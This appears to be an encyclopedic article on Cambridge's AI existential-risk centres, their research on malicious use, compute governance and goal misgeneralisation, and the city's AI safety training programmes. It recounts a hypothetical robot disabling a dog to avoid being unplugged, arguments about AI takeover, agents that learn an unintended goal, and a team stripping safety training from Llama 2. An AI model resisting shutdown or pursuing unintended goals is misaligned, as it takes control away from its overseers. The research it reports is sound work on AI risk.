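# Cambridge, England as a centre of AI existential-risk research and safety training

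## How Cambridge founded its centres on existential risk and AI

The University of Cambridge has two research centres that study how artificial intelligence might transform or end human civilisation. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) dates from 2012 and covers AI together with engineered disease, climate change, nuclear war and other large threats. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) opened in 2016 and studies only AI, including its benefits as well as its dangers. Since about 2021, several organisations in the city have also trained newcomers to work on the risks of AI. Their funders and aims are separate from those of the two centres.

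### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation would not recover. In interviews that the Templeton World Charity Foundation recorded around 2017, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, gave two examples: an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, and a nuclear war whose survivors could not rebuild. Huw Price, a philosopher and one of CSER's founders, said in the same interviews that a laboratory-made virus could kill millions of people without threatening the species. Price also repeated an argument from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit for treating extinction as a special case. On this argument, a disease that kills everyone is much worse than one that kills 98 per cent, not just slightly worse as people tend to think, because it also prevents every later generation, perhaps many billions of people, from existing.

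AI safety is research and practice meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, by accident or through misuse. AI alignment is the part concerned with making a system pursue the aims its designers intend. Price explained that this is difficult because an AI is a machine that maximises a complicated function of many variables, and it may succeed by changing one that nobody thought to mention, such as the amount of oxygen in the air. Switching the machine off may not solve the problem. Price borrowed an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in which a robot told to keep the floor clean disables the family dog because the dog is about to pull out the robot's power cord, which would stop it from cleaning.

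AI governance means the laws, institutions, standards and agreements that steer how people build and use AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2012, CSER's founders rarely used either term and talked instead about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the full breadth of human abilities.

### Three founders and a broad remit

In the summer of 2011 Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype. Price recalled in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price was on his way to Cambridge to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. In *My Route to Existential Risk*, he explained that he already knew someone there with similar worries,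 the cosmologist Martin Rees, who was then master of Trinity College and a former president of the Royal Society. Rees wrote mostly about the dangers of biotechnology. Price introduced him to Tallinn.

Tallinn lectured in Cambridge on AI and the future of humanity on 1 February 2012, at the invitation of the university's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP, 2012). By June the three men were issuing statements as the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk, and in November the University of Cambridge announced their proposal for a centre. The first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015, according to *About us* by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). For its first three years, CSER consisted mainly of its three founders and a list of distinguished advisers, including Stephen Hawking.

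Each founder supplied something the others lacked. Tallinn had credibility as a technologist, and Price told the university's press office how impressed he was that a man "with his feet so firmly on the ground in the industry" took the danger seriously. Rees had scientific standing, which gave him what he calls convening power, the ability to get leading experts into a room. Price told the Templeton interviewer that his own contribution was "academic engineering". He wanted to build a community of researchers with links across disciplines, to government and to technology companies.

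Price admitted in 2012 that the subject could sound like science fiction. But if some of these risks are real, he argued, it is dangerous for serious researchers to avoid them because they sound silly. Basing the work at an old scientific university could make the subject respectable. This argument does not depend on a high estimate of the risk, and Price had no firm estimate. Around 2017 he put the existential risk this century from AI, and likewise from synthetic biology, at between 0 and 10 per cent, adding that he was a philosopher relying on what better-informed people had told him.

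*The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (The Kurzweil Library, 2012) quoted the founders' first statement, which listed AI, biotechnology and artificial life, nanotechnology and extreme climate change, but not nuclear war. Price later said that CSER had not made nuclear war a central concern, because the founders wanted to concentrate on new, fast-changing technologies that few people studied. Nuclear weapons became prominent only under the centre's more recent directors.

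Price kept the remit wide mainly for practical reasons. The people he hoped to recruit had interests that crossed any sharp line between one risk and another, or between existential and merely catastrophic risks, and the research questions on either side of such a line are much the same. His colleague Catherine Rhodes, who worked on biological threats, had a more substantive reason. She doubted that any single biological threat was existential by itself and worried about several disasters happening together. S. M. Amadae, CSER's current director, says in the *Physics Today* article *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (Feder, 2026) that a volcanic eruption, a changing climate and a nuclear winter can all cause food shortages, so one set of preparations may help against all of them. This breadth means that AI has to share a small staff, fourteen full-time members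 by CSER's count, with all the other risks.

### The founders' case

Rees had been making the general argument since *Our Final Century* (2003), published in the United States as *Our Final Hour*, and he returned to it in *On the Future* (2018). The argument, as pieced together from *On the Future* and his interviews, has five premises.

1. The Earth is about 45 million centuries old, and this is the first century in which one species can determine the planet's future.
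2. New technology gives small groups the power to cause a global disaster. Nuclear weapons need large, conspicuous facilities. A dangerous pathogen needs only equipment that many university and industrial laboratories own, so inspectors cannot hope to find every misuse.
3. Modern societies break more easily than older ones. Rees told Salon (2018) that medieval towns carried on fatalistically after the Black Death, whereas people now expect hospital treatment and depend on long supply chains.
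4. Some of these events would do so much damage that even one is too many, which rules out learning from mistakes.
5. Very few people study such events, "a few dozen people at most" by Rees's count around 2017. Cutting the probability of one by a thousandth would therefore repay the effort.

The second premise looks the strongest, since it rests on an observable difference between a uranium plant and a biology laboratory. The economist Robin Hanson disputed the first in *On the Future by Rees* on Overcoming Bias, arguing that humans have been altering the climate and the living world for a very long time. On the third, Rees told the Templeton interviewer that social breakdown became a risk once cases in a pandemic reached perhaps 0.1 per cent of the population. Covid-19 cases far exceeded that level in most countries without social breakdown, although the disease was much milder than the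 ones he had in mind.

None of this requires extinction to be likely. Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future* summed up the 2003 book as giving humanity "only a marginal chance" of surviving the century. But Rees recalled, in a passage that Hanson quotes, that he had not expected people to wipe themselves out, though he had thought they would be lucky to avoid "devastating breakdowns". Discussing *On the Future* in a Sunday Times interview, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reproduced in part, he similarly predicted a "bumpy ride" with at least some catastrophic setbacks.

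Hawking, the Cambridge physicist, made an argument about AI alone. "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race," he said in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, in December 2014. He reasoned that such a machine would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, while slow biological evolution held humans back; Silicon Republic's *Stephen Hawking* (2014) quoted him at more length. Jack Good, a Cambridge-trained mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, had described a similar idea in 1965. He wrote that an ultra-intelligent machine would set off an "intelligence explosion" and be the last invention people needed to make.

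When Hawking opened CFI on 19 October 2016, he said he saw no deep difference between what a brain and a computer can achieve, and concluded that computers could in theory match human intelligence and then exceed it, according to the transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. He warned that an AI might in time develop a will of its own that conflicted with ours. He also warned of autonomous weapons, economic disruption, and new ways for the few to oppress the many, none of which requires superhuman AI. But he hoped AI might help end disease and poverty and repair some of the damage of industrialisation. He said that powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity", and that there was no way yet to know which.

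In 2012, Price used the example of gorillas to explain how a machine more intelligent than humans could harm them without malice. Gorillas are dying out, he said, though people bear them no ill will, because people control their environment and change it to suit human needs. An AI pursuing its own goals might disregard human needs in the same way. The comparison does not establish that engineers would build a machine with such goals, or when, and Price and Tallinn themselves stressed how uncertain their projections were.

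Rees and Hawking disagree about timing. *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (Rees, 2015) describes the dispute over AI as one about the rate of travel, not the direction. Rees accepts the direction, and can well imagine electronic minds replacing biological ones over billions of years. But in the Templeton interviews he called a machine takeover "rather remote in the future" and joked that for the next decade or two real stupidity would be a bigger threat than artificial intelligence. Asked to rank his fears, he put the misuse of biology and cyberattacks first in the short term, and named climate change and species loss as longer-term worries.

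Rees's ranking of the risks has hardly changed since those remarks, which predate ChatGPT. On the podcast Keen On America, in an episode recorded after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton won his 2024 Nobel prize, Rees was still "very skeptical" about an AI takeover and more afraid of engineered pathogens and of failures in the networks on which daily life depends. In August 2026 Feder reported that Rees's worst nightmares were an engineered pandemic and the breakdown of global electricity and internet networks. Rees treats AI mostly as something that makes other dangers worse.

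Price's view is closer to Hawking's. When asked which risk worried him most for his grandchildren, he said AI, because he thinks it could end in utopia or catastrophe with little in between, whereas synthetic biology offers many ordinary benefits and a small chance of disaster. CSER's founders have therefore never agreed on how high AI should rank on the centre's list of risks, and its broad remit meant they did not have to.

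### A separate centre for AI

CFI began as a grant proposal that Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh developed at CSER. In December 2015, three months after CSER's first postdocs arrived, the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, awarded Cambridge £10 million over ten years to study the opportunities and challenges of AI. Price became director, with the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy. Three other universities joined as partners, or "spokes": Oxford, under Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*; Imperial College London, under Murray Shanahan; and Berkeley, under Stuart Russell.

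The new centre, CFI, was set up separately rather than as a department of CSER because its scope would be broader, as Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) explained in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*. CSER's work on AI dealt with catastrophe and superintelligence. CFI would keep long-term safety at its core but would also study nearer problems, such as lethal autonomous weapons, and broader ones, such as the different kinds of intelligence. Price explained the difference using a self-driving car. Its passengers want to get safely from A to B, but with AI as a whole nobody yet knows where B is. CSER could work on the safety of the journey, and CFI would also ask which destination was worth choosing.

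That framing allowed people who doubted the founders' premises to take part. Margaret Boden, a pioneer of cognitive science, sat on CFI's advisory board and spoke at its launch, although Price counted her among those who thought AGI unlikely in this century or even the next. She warned that evening that AI's limitations become dangerous when people use it uncritically. CFI's seven opening projects were similarly mixed, including one on trust and transparency and another on regulating autonomous weapons.

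Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the grant to create about ten postdoctoral posts across the four universities, and argued that ten years of secure funding would let talented people make a lasting career in the field. CSER had no comparable funding and depended on a series of smaller grants, each with its own purpose and end date.

### One institute, a degree and a change of directors

In November 2023 the university brought CSER, CFI and a third centre, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. Researchers at the third centre, unlike those at the other two, build AI systems, such as software that lets people with severe disabilities type with their eyes. The centre's director, Anna Korhonen, said in the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* that the merger would bring together people who develop AI and people who study its consequences.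 The institute belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities, and its first director, Stephen Cave, is a philosopher.

Teaching has grown alongside the research. By the time of the merger, CFI's master's course in AI ethics and society was entering its fourth year, and CFI had just started an MPhil (a one-year master's degree) in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms. CSER followed in autumn 2025 with an MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, which reflects the centre's wide remit and is not a course in AI safety. The first class had about 30 students from 14 countries, with backgrounds ranging from mathematics to medicine. They graduated in July 2026 and were moving into fields including finance, the civil service and think tanks, Feder reported. CSER plans to admit its first PhD students in autumn 2027.

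CSER has also changed directors twice in less than two years. Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University with a long interest in nuclear secrecy, took over in July 2023. Amadae, a political scientist who works on nuclear war and on how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks, succeeded him in March 2025. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* gives that date for her arrival as director from the University of Helsinki. The University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, from May 2026, calls her "the new Director", but it also has her joining "last year", and a CSER job advertisement on Bright Network with a closing date of 6 July 2025 already names her as Centre Director.

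Outside donors have paid for much of this. In CSER's early years the Templeton World Charity Foundation funded five postdocs and some of the time of several senior researchers. Other funders covered posts in synthetic biology, environmental tipping points and AI policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh told the foundation's interviewer that traditional funding bodies did not readily support such far-reaching, interdisciplinary work. Later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and has Rees on its scientific advisory board, paid for a five-year directorship. CSER could not have recruited a director without this $1 million grant, according to the institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023). The funding would run to mid-2028, though it is unclear whether it passed to Amadae when Connelly left.

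CFI's position has become less secure. Its ten-year Leverhulme grant, counted from the October 2016 launch, ends in October 2026. The University of Cambridge's fundraising page, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, now lists only Imperial and Berkeley as partner universities. It invites donations from philanthropists and from companies that share the centre's aims, and some of those companies may well build the technology that CFI studies.

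## What Cambridge researchers have found about AI risk

Cambridge's research on AI risk comes from two parts of the university. CSER and CFI mostly study governance, often in large teams with researchers at Oxford and AI companies. Technical research on alignment centred on the Department of Engineering, where machine-learning researcher David Krueger led a group from June 2021 to September 2024. Most of the resulting papers have authors at several institutions, and Cambridge's share of the work varies widely.

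### Deliberate misuse

In February 2017 Shahar Avin of CSER and Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute chaired a two-day workshop in Oxford on how people might deliberately use AI to do harm. Specialists in cybersecurity, AI and robotics gave talks, and small groups then worked through possible attacks and defences. On the second day a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and practical. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) presented the conclusions. Avin and Brundage led the drafting, and four of the 26 authors came from CSER: Avin, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Simon Beard and Haydn Belfield.

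*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) considers only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. Its main argument is that AI lowers the cost of attacks that used to require skilled labour. In spear phishing, for example, an attacker researches one person and writes a message tailored to trick them. Because this takes time, criminals had to choose between sending a few convincing messages and sending many crude ones. AI that does the research and writing lets them send many convincing messages. More people can therefore attack more victims, including some who were not worth the trouble before.

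AI also makes new attacks possible. The authors' examples include imitating a person's voice, steering a swarm of drones that no human team could control, and altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. They also expected attacks to become harder to trace. In politics, they worried about surveillance and targeted propaganda, especially under authoritarian governments.

Their most contentious proposal was that AI researchers should reconsider publishing everything. They asked whether risky AI results should be assessed before publication, much as computer-security researchers already hold back some details of the flaws they find. They left the question open because openness has clear benefits and a company could use safety as an excuse for commercial secrecy.

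All of this rests on expert judgement, illustrated with invented scenarios such as a cleaning robot that carries a bomb into a ministry. The report gives no probabilities, so even now that the five years it covered are over, it is hard to assess how accurate its predictions were. Some were almost certain to come true, such as the prediction that malicious use would grow as AI use grew. A more informative prediction was that protecting people from manipulation would be much harder than protecting computers from hacking.

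### Governing AI through its chips

The 2018 report also raised the question of whether governments could monitor the inputs to AI, such as hardware, talent, code and data. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that the best input to govern is compute, meaning the chips and machine time that developers use to train and run AI models. Belfield, by then at CFI, was one of the three corresponding authors and is listed third, in rough order of contribution. The other three Cambridge authors (Avin, the machine-learning researcher Adrian Weller and the economist Diane Coyle) are among the last four names. Five of the 19 authors gave an affiliation with OpenAI, one of the companies that rules on compute would cover.

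The argument begins with the importance of compute to frontier AI. The compute used to train notable systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, and the increases reliably improved performance. A government that can see and control compute therefore has some influence over the most capable models. The paper then compares compute with the other things a developer needs, rating each on four properties.

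| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect it? | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Can its owner keep others from using it? | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Can officials measure it? | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Do a few suppliers control it? | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

The ratings follow from compute being physical. A large AI data centre can cover several football fields and draw as much power as tens of thousands of American homes. Only one customer can use a chip at a time, whereas data and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy once published. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. The supply of chips also depends on very few companies. TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML builds.

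Cambridge researchers have argued against regulating only what people do with finished AI models, as most safety law does with products. They said that running a copy of a model takes far less compute than training it, so officials would struggle to find every copy. Thieves could also steal a model that its developer had never released, and some models might be dangerous even inside the company that built them.

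Governments could use their control over compute to make cloud companies identify their largest customers and report very large training runs, or to keep an international register of AI chips. They could direct compute towards beneficial projects, or pool it in a joint international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics centre. More speculatively, they could require chips that stop working when a licence expires, or that start a risky training run only after several parties have approved it, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. The authors disagreed about which of these ideas, if any, were desirable, and called the hardware controls unproven.

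In October 2023, an executive order from President Biden set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, an amount of computing that would then have cost at least $100 million to rent. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledged several limits to regulating AI through computing power. Better algorithms and cheaper chips mean that reaching any given level of ability costs less each year. If developers learn to split training across many small sites, inspectors will find it harder to detect. Some specialised models may be dangerous even at a small scale. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4. Controls on training also do little about what happens to a model afterwards. One team used a single chip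 and $200 to remove the safety training from a Llama 2 model that Meta had made public.

Cambridge researchers have defended compute controls on the grounds that, although a model as good as GPT-4 gets cheaper to build every year, the best model of the day gets more expensive, and only a few companies can afford to build it. This argument holds if the worst dangers appear first in the largest models. Even then, the controls mainly delay those dangers, because the same abilities will later become cheap enough to develop outside them.

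Monitoring compute could also expose private or commercial information, and a government that controls the chips could abuse that power. The authors therefore wanted to exempt consumer hardware altogether. They estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips produced in 2022. They also warned that denying chips to a rival country encourages smuggling and gives the rival a reason to build its own supply chain.

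### The argument about an AI race

That last warning has become a central subject for AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), a programme that CSER and CFI run together. Its stated aims are to understand how AI could have extreme or long-lasting effects, find ways to influence those effects, and work with governments and companies to put policies into practice. In 2025 and 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh used both research and policy work to dispute the idea that the United States and China are racing each other to build AGI.

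*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examined the danger that race rhetoric, as well as a real race, could tempt developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. The malicious-use report of the same year excluded competition between developers from its scope.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* disputes the strong version of the claim that the US and China are racing to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a long passage that appears to come from that paper. According to the passage, a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, but almost all the people promoting the strong version of the claim are in the West, and many of them stand to profit from it. The passage describes the real race to AGI as mainly between American companies.

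Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote a second paper with three co-authors, one of whom presented much of its evidence in Transformer, an AI policy publication. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will explore ways of developing general AI. The Chinese government has also not pooled the country's chips in a single national project, which a serious state attempt at AGI would require. In the United States, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required companies to safety-test their most powerful models, warned that it would give China the lead.

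This evidence is better on American motives than on Chinese intentions. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. Their companies spend much less on it than American ones do, but Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale makes little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If she is right, some of China's restraint may result from American export controls and could end when the chip shortage does.

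In Washington, at least, officials treated AI as a race. Transformer cites Axios reporting that senior Biden officials judged every move on AI by whether it would keep China from getting there first. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that a false belief in a race can fulfil itself by pushing both countries into one.

The argument is awkward for existential-risk researchers because some people from their own field helped shape the policy. Transformer, citing a WIRED report, traces the 2022 chip export controls partly to Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute. Other scholars of AI risk have still taken up Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites both *The Most Dangerous Fiction* and what seems to be the second paper, *When the Chips Are Down*, in a section on how to prevent a race to superintelligence.

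AI:FAR is only one part of CFI. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, an early overview for the European Philosophy of Science Association, Price counted ten projects, up from seven at the launch. A few were technical, such as aligning AI with human values and making machine learning fair and understandable. Others were in the humanities and social sciences, including one on AI and democracy and one on the stories people tell about intelligent machines.

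### An agent that learned the wrong goal

The best-known alignment paper from Krueger's years at Cambridge is about CoinRun, a small video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In each level, a character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. The software can generate as many different levels as researchers want, so a program cannot do well by memorising a route.

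In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a game-playing agent on 100,000 levels. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. During training, a coin always lay next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level. For the test, the researchers moved the coin to a random spot that the agent could reach. The agent still moved skilfully through the level, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

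During training, getting the coin and running to the right had earned exactly the same reward, so the agent had no reason to learn the first goal when the second was easier. The researchers had specified the reward correctly, giving it only for the coin. The result is troubling for alignment because it shows that a designer can specify the right goal and still get a system that pursues another one.

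To find out what the agent had learned, the researchers let it pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, so its goal was to go right rather than to reach the wall. The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, had learned a different wrong goal. It gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and across 950 images, whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to its estimates.

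The failure also appeared in mazes. The researchers trained one agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The agent could have learned to follow either colour or shape from its training, and it happened to learn colour.

Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralisation and distinguished it from an ordinary loss of ability. Their conference slides illustrated loss of ability by changing the picture's contrast, which corrupts what the agent sees. An agent that has lost its ability blunders about or gets stuck. An agent with the wrong goal still has all its skills and uses them to do something its designers did not want, so more skill could make the outcome worse.

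They also turned the distinction into a formal test, which compares two probabilities for the path τ that an agent follows. p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over the possible goals, and p_dev(τ) is its probability if the agent is a "device" that follows fixed rules without any goal. If the agent earns little reward but p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ), it has the wrong goal. On a simple grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, against 0.07 for one that had lost its way. However, the researchers had constructed these paths to fit the categories, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in anything much more complicated than a grid.

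The failure in CoinRun was easy to fix. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent pursued the right goal far more often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a different team reproduced the failure and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to teach the agent to find them anywhere. But both teams already knew which wrong goal to look for, and the designers of a more complex system may not.

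Only part of the credit belongs to Cambridge. Lauro Langosco, who was at the university, and Jack Koch each had the idea of demonstrating the failure, and they met their co-authors through AI Safety Camp, a volunteer-run research programme. Lee Sharkey, then at Tübingen, thought of the CoinRun experiment. Krueger joined after the first version appeared online in 2021. He proposed the formal definition and one of the maze experiments, and did much of the writing for the version published at a leading machine-learning conference in 2022.

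### Training against the worst case

A later paper, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), addresses the problem of the unknown wrong goal. It first proves that ordinary training, which maximises the average reward over all levels, can fail. If the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour in only a small share α of the levels, and the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most α on average. If training stops once the agent is within some margin ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, the wrong goal can go unnoticed.

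The alternative is to minimise regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets in a level and the most that any agent could have got there. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels where regret is greatest, and the agent trains on those. An agent that always runs to the corner of a maze has high regret wherever the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary keeps choosing those mazes. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. In theory, training that gets within ε of that minimum guarantees a regret of at most ε in every level, however rare.

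In practice the method helped but did not always work. The researchers tested it in three maze games, varying the share of informative levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In two of the games, agents given ordinary training learned the wrong goal until the share reached about 10 per cent. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1 per cent. The strongest version succeeded at every share above zero in all three games, but it had the unrealistic advantage of an algorithm that calculated the best possible score for each maze. When the same adversary had to estimate that score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complicated game, where a mouse collects keys to open chests.

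The authors also assumed that the informative situations can be created in training and that the reward in them is reliable. Both conditions are easy to meet in a maze, but meeting them may be most of the problem for a general-purpose AI system working in the outside world.

### After Krueger

The minimax paper's author list shows that the group had dispersed by July 2025. Krueger is listed under Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, where he had moved in September 2024. Usman Anwar, one of his doctoral students, was still at Cambridge. Karim Abdel Sadek, one of the two lead authors, had no Cambridge post but had received support from the ERA fellowship, a training programme in the city.

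When Krueger left, Cambridge lost a faculty member who could take on doctoral students specifically to work on alignment. His existing students could finish their degrees, but prospective students had a reason to apply to Montreal instead. The remaining research is more scattered. Weller works on trustworthy machine learning, which overlaps with alignment, and some of the city's technical safety research now takes place outside the university, at organisations such as Geodesic Research.

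While at Cambridge, Krueger also helped to initiate a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety published it in May 2023, and its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In 2025 Krueger founded Evitable, a non-profit that tries to rally the public against the race to build superintelligence.

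## How Cambridge trains people for AI safety work

A few small non-profits provide most of Cambridge's training in AI safety, outside the university's degree courses. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) teaches beginners and runs MARS, a part-time research programme. ERA runs a full-time research fellowship. Meridian provides an office, employment and administration for CAISH and similar projects, and also hosts researchers who have finished their training.

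A newcomer could go through all of them in that order, and some people nearly do. Zach Liu, a Cambridge engineering student, ran CAISH's student committee for a couple of years, took part in MARS and then joined ERA's summer fellowship, according to ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*.

### From a first workshop to a full-time fellowship

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) described its goal in a 2025 job advertisement as "a reliable pipeline from education to real jobs". The pipeline starts with CAISH's six-week course, the *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track*. In early 2025 the course was open to students and professionals, took three to five hours a week and required no background in AI. Participants began with up to three introductory workshops, and only those who did the assignments well enough could continue. They then chose at least four more workshops, on subjects ranging from the inner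 workings of neural networks to the effect of chip sanctions on rivalry between countries.

Cambridge students with stronger technical skills can apply for paid work through the Cambridge AI Safety Research Assistantships (CASRA) scheme. Its plan was for fewer than ten students to each assist a safety researcher in the city for eight hours a week over one term.

In MARS (Mentorship for Alignment Researchers), small teams carry out their own research project under an experienced researcher from a university, think tank or AI company. CAISH's *MARS 2.0*, which covers the early 2025 round, asked technical applicants for programming and machine-learning skills, and governance applicants for strong analysis and writing. Participants worked as volunteers, met their mentor weekly and presented their results at a symposium. Some earlier participants had published at EMNLP, a leading conference on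 natural language processing.

The fifth round, MARS V, ran from July to October 2026. Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *MARS V* (2026) listed two to four weeks of preparation, one week in person, and eight to ten weeks of remote work, so people could complete the programme without spending much time in Cambridge. Each team had a research manager and a computing budget of at least $2,000. The tracker gave the location as Cambridge, but a notice to mathematics students from the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) said the in-person week would be in Oxford.

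ERA's fellowship is a much bigger commitment. ERA plans to take 30 to 35 fellows in winter 2027, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, divided between technical safety, governance, and technical governance, which includes ways to check whether AI developers are following the rules. Anyone aged 18 or over can apply. Applicants first answer short essay questions, and about a fifth reach an interview. Each fellow has a weekly hour-long call with an outside mentor, and an ERA research manager keeps the project on course. Fellows must present their work at a symposium and submit something written, such as a policy brief, a technical report or documented code.

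| Programme | Length | Time per week | Pay and housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Track, 2025 | 6 weeks | 3–5 hours | Unpaid |
| MARS V, 2026 | 1 week in person, then 8–10 weeks | 8–15 hours or more in the remote part | Free to join; housing for the first week |
| ERA, winter 2026 | 8 weeks | Full time | About £5,250, with housing |
| ERA, winter 2027 | 10 weeks | Full time | £10,000, without housing |

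An ERA fellow working 40 hours a week would put in about 400 hours, compared with roughly 64 to 150 for the remote part of MARS and 18 to 30 for the Fast-Track.

ERA's pay seems to have risen by about half in a year, but most of the increase may go on rent. Fellows in winter 2026 received free accommodation and a salary at a rate of £34,125 a year, or about £656 a week (Ogar, 2025, *Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*; Mansoura University, *The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship (Winter 2026)*). Fellows in winter 2027 will get £1,000 a week but have to find their own housing. Before tax, those who rent a room for less than £344 a week will be better off than the 2026 fellows were. MATS, a competing 12-week fellowship, is more generous, paying $6,400 a month and providing housing.

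After a fellowship, people often have a research idea but no job where they can pursue it. In April 2025, Meridian and CAISH ran a one-week programme to help them turn these ideas into fundable proposals. Meridian's *Visiting Researcher* advertises a residency of three to twelve months for people with their own research in alignment, governance or forecasting. Meridian provides a workspace, colleagues and some help managing the research. ERA keeps some of its best fellows on in full-time, funded posts for six months or more, according to its *About the Fellowship*.

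### How ERA came to concentrate on AI

Nandini Shiralkar, a student at Trinity College, founded ERA in 2021, during the pandemic, as the summer fellowship of the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative. It became a separate non-profit project in 2023 under the name Existential Risk Alliance. That summer it took 31 fellows from more than 600 applicants, according to Trinity College's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023). The fellowship still covered climate tipping points, biological catastrophes and nuclear strategy as well as AI. Shiralkar told the college that she wanted to build a community and make the fellows better researchers, and that publishing research was not the main aim.

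In 2024 ERA limited the fellowship to AI. It argued that Cambridge had an unusual concentration of AI researchers who could mentor fellows, including some at CFI and in Krueger's group. ERA also thought its AI fellows had been especially successful. Four of the six former fellows whose stories it publicised had continued to work on AI safety.

Two former ERA research managers were not persuaded by the case for specialising in AI. One recalled that there had been many more AI fellows than others, and that they had been more senior when they arrived. The other, who had worked with the climate fellows, thought that the seven there had ever been were too few for a fair comparison. They also argued that if nearby organisations were a reason to specialise in AI, then having CSER nearby was a reason to keep covering many risks. The second manager accepted that junior people could find jobs more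 easily in AI safety than in other existential-risk work. That seems the best argument for the change, though it makes ERA's contribution harder to measure, since people who can find jobs easily may not need a fellowship.

### One main funder

The American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has supported every stage of this route. ERA had received about $1.75 million from it by December 2023, according to the EA Forum's *Existential Risk Alliance*. That included a 2023 grant of £661,720. If the grant paid only for that summer's fellowship, it came to about £21,000 per fellow.

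The sum for 2024 is uncertain because Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risk Alliance Cambridge AI Fellowship* gives it as both £809,000 and $832,814, which do not match at any exchange rate from that year. In 2025 the support grew to £1,876,458 for two fellowships and a conference, according to Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025*.

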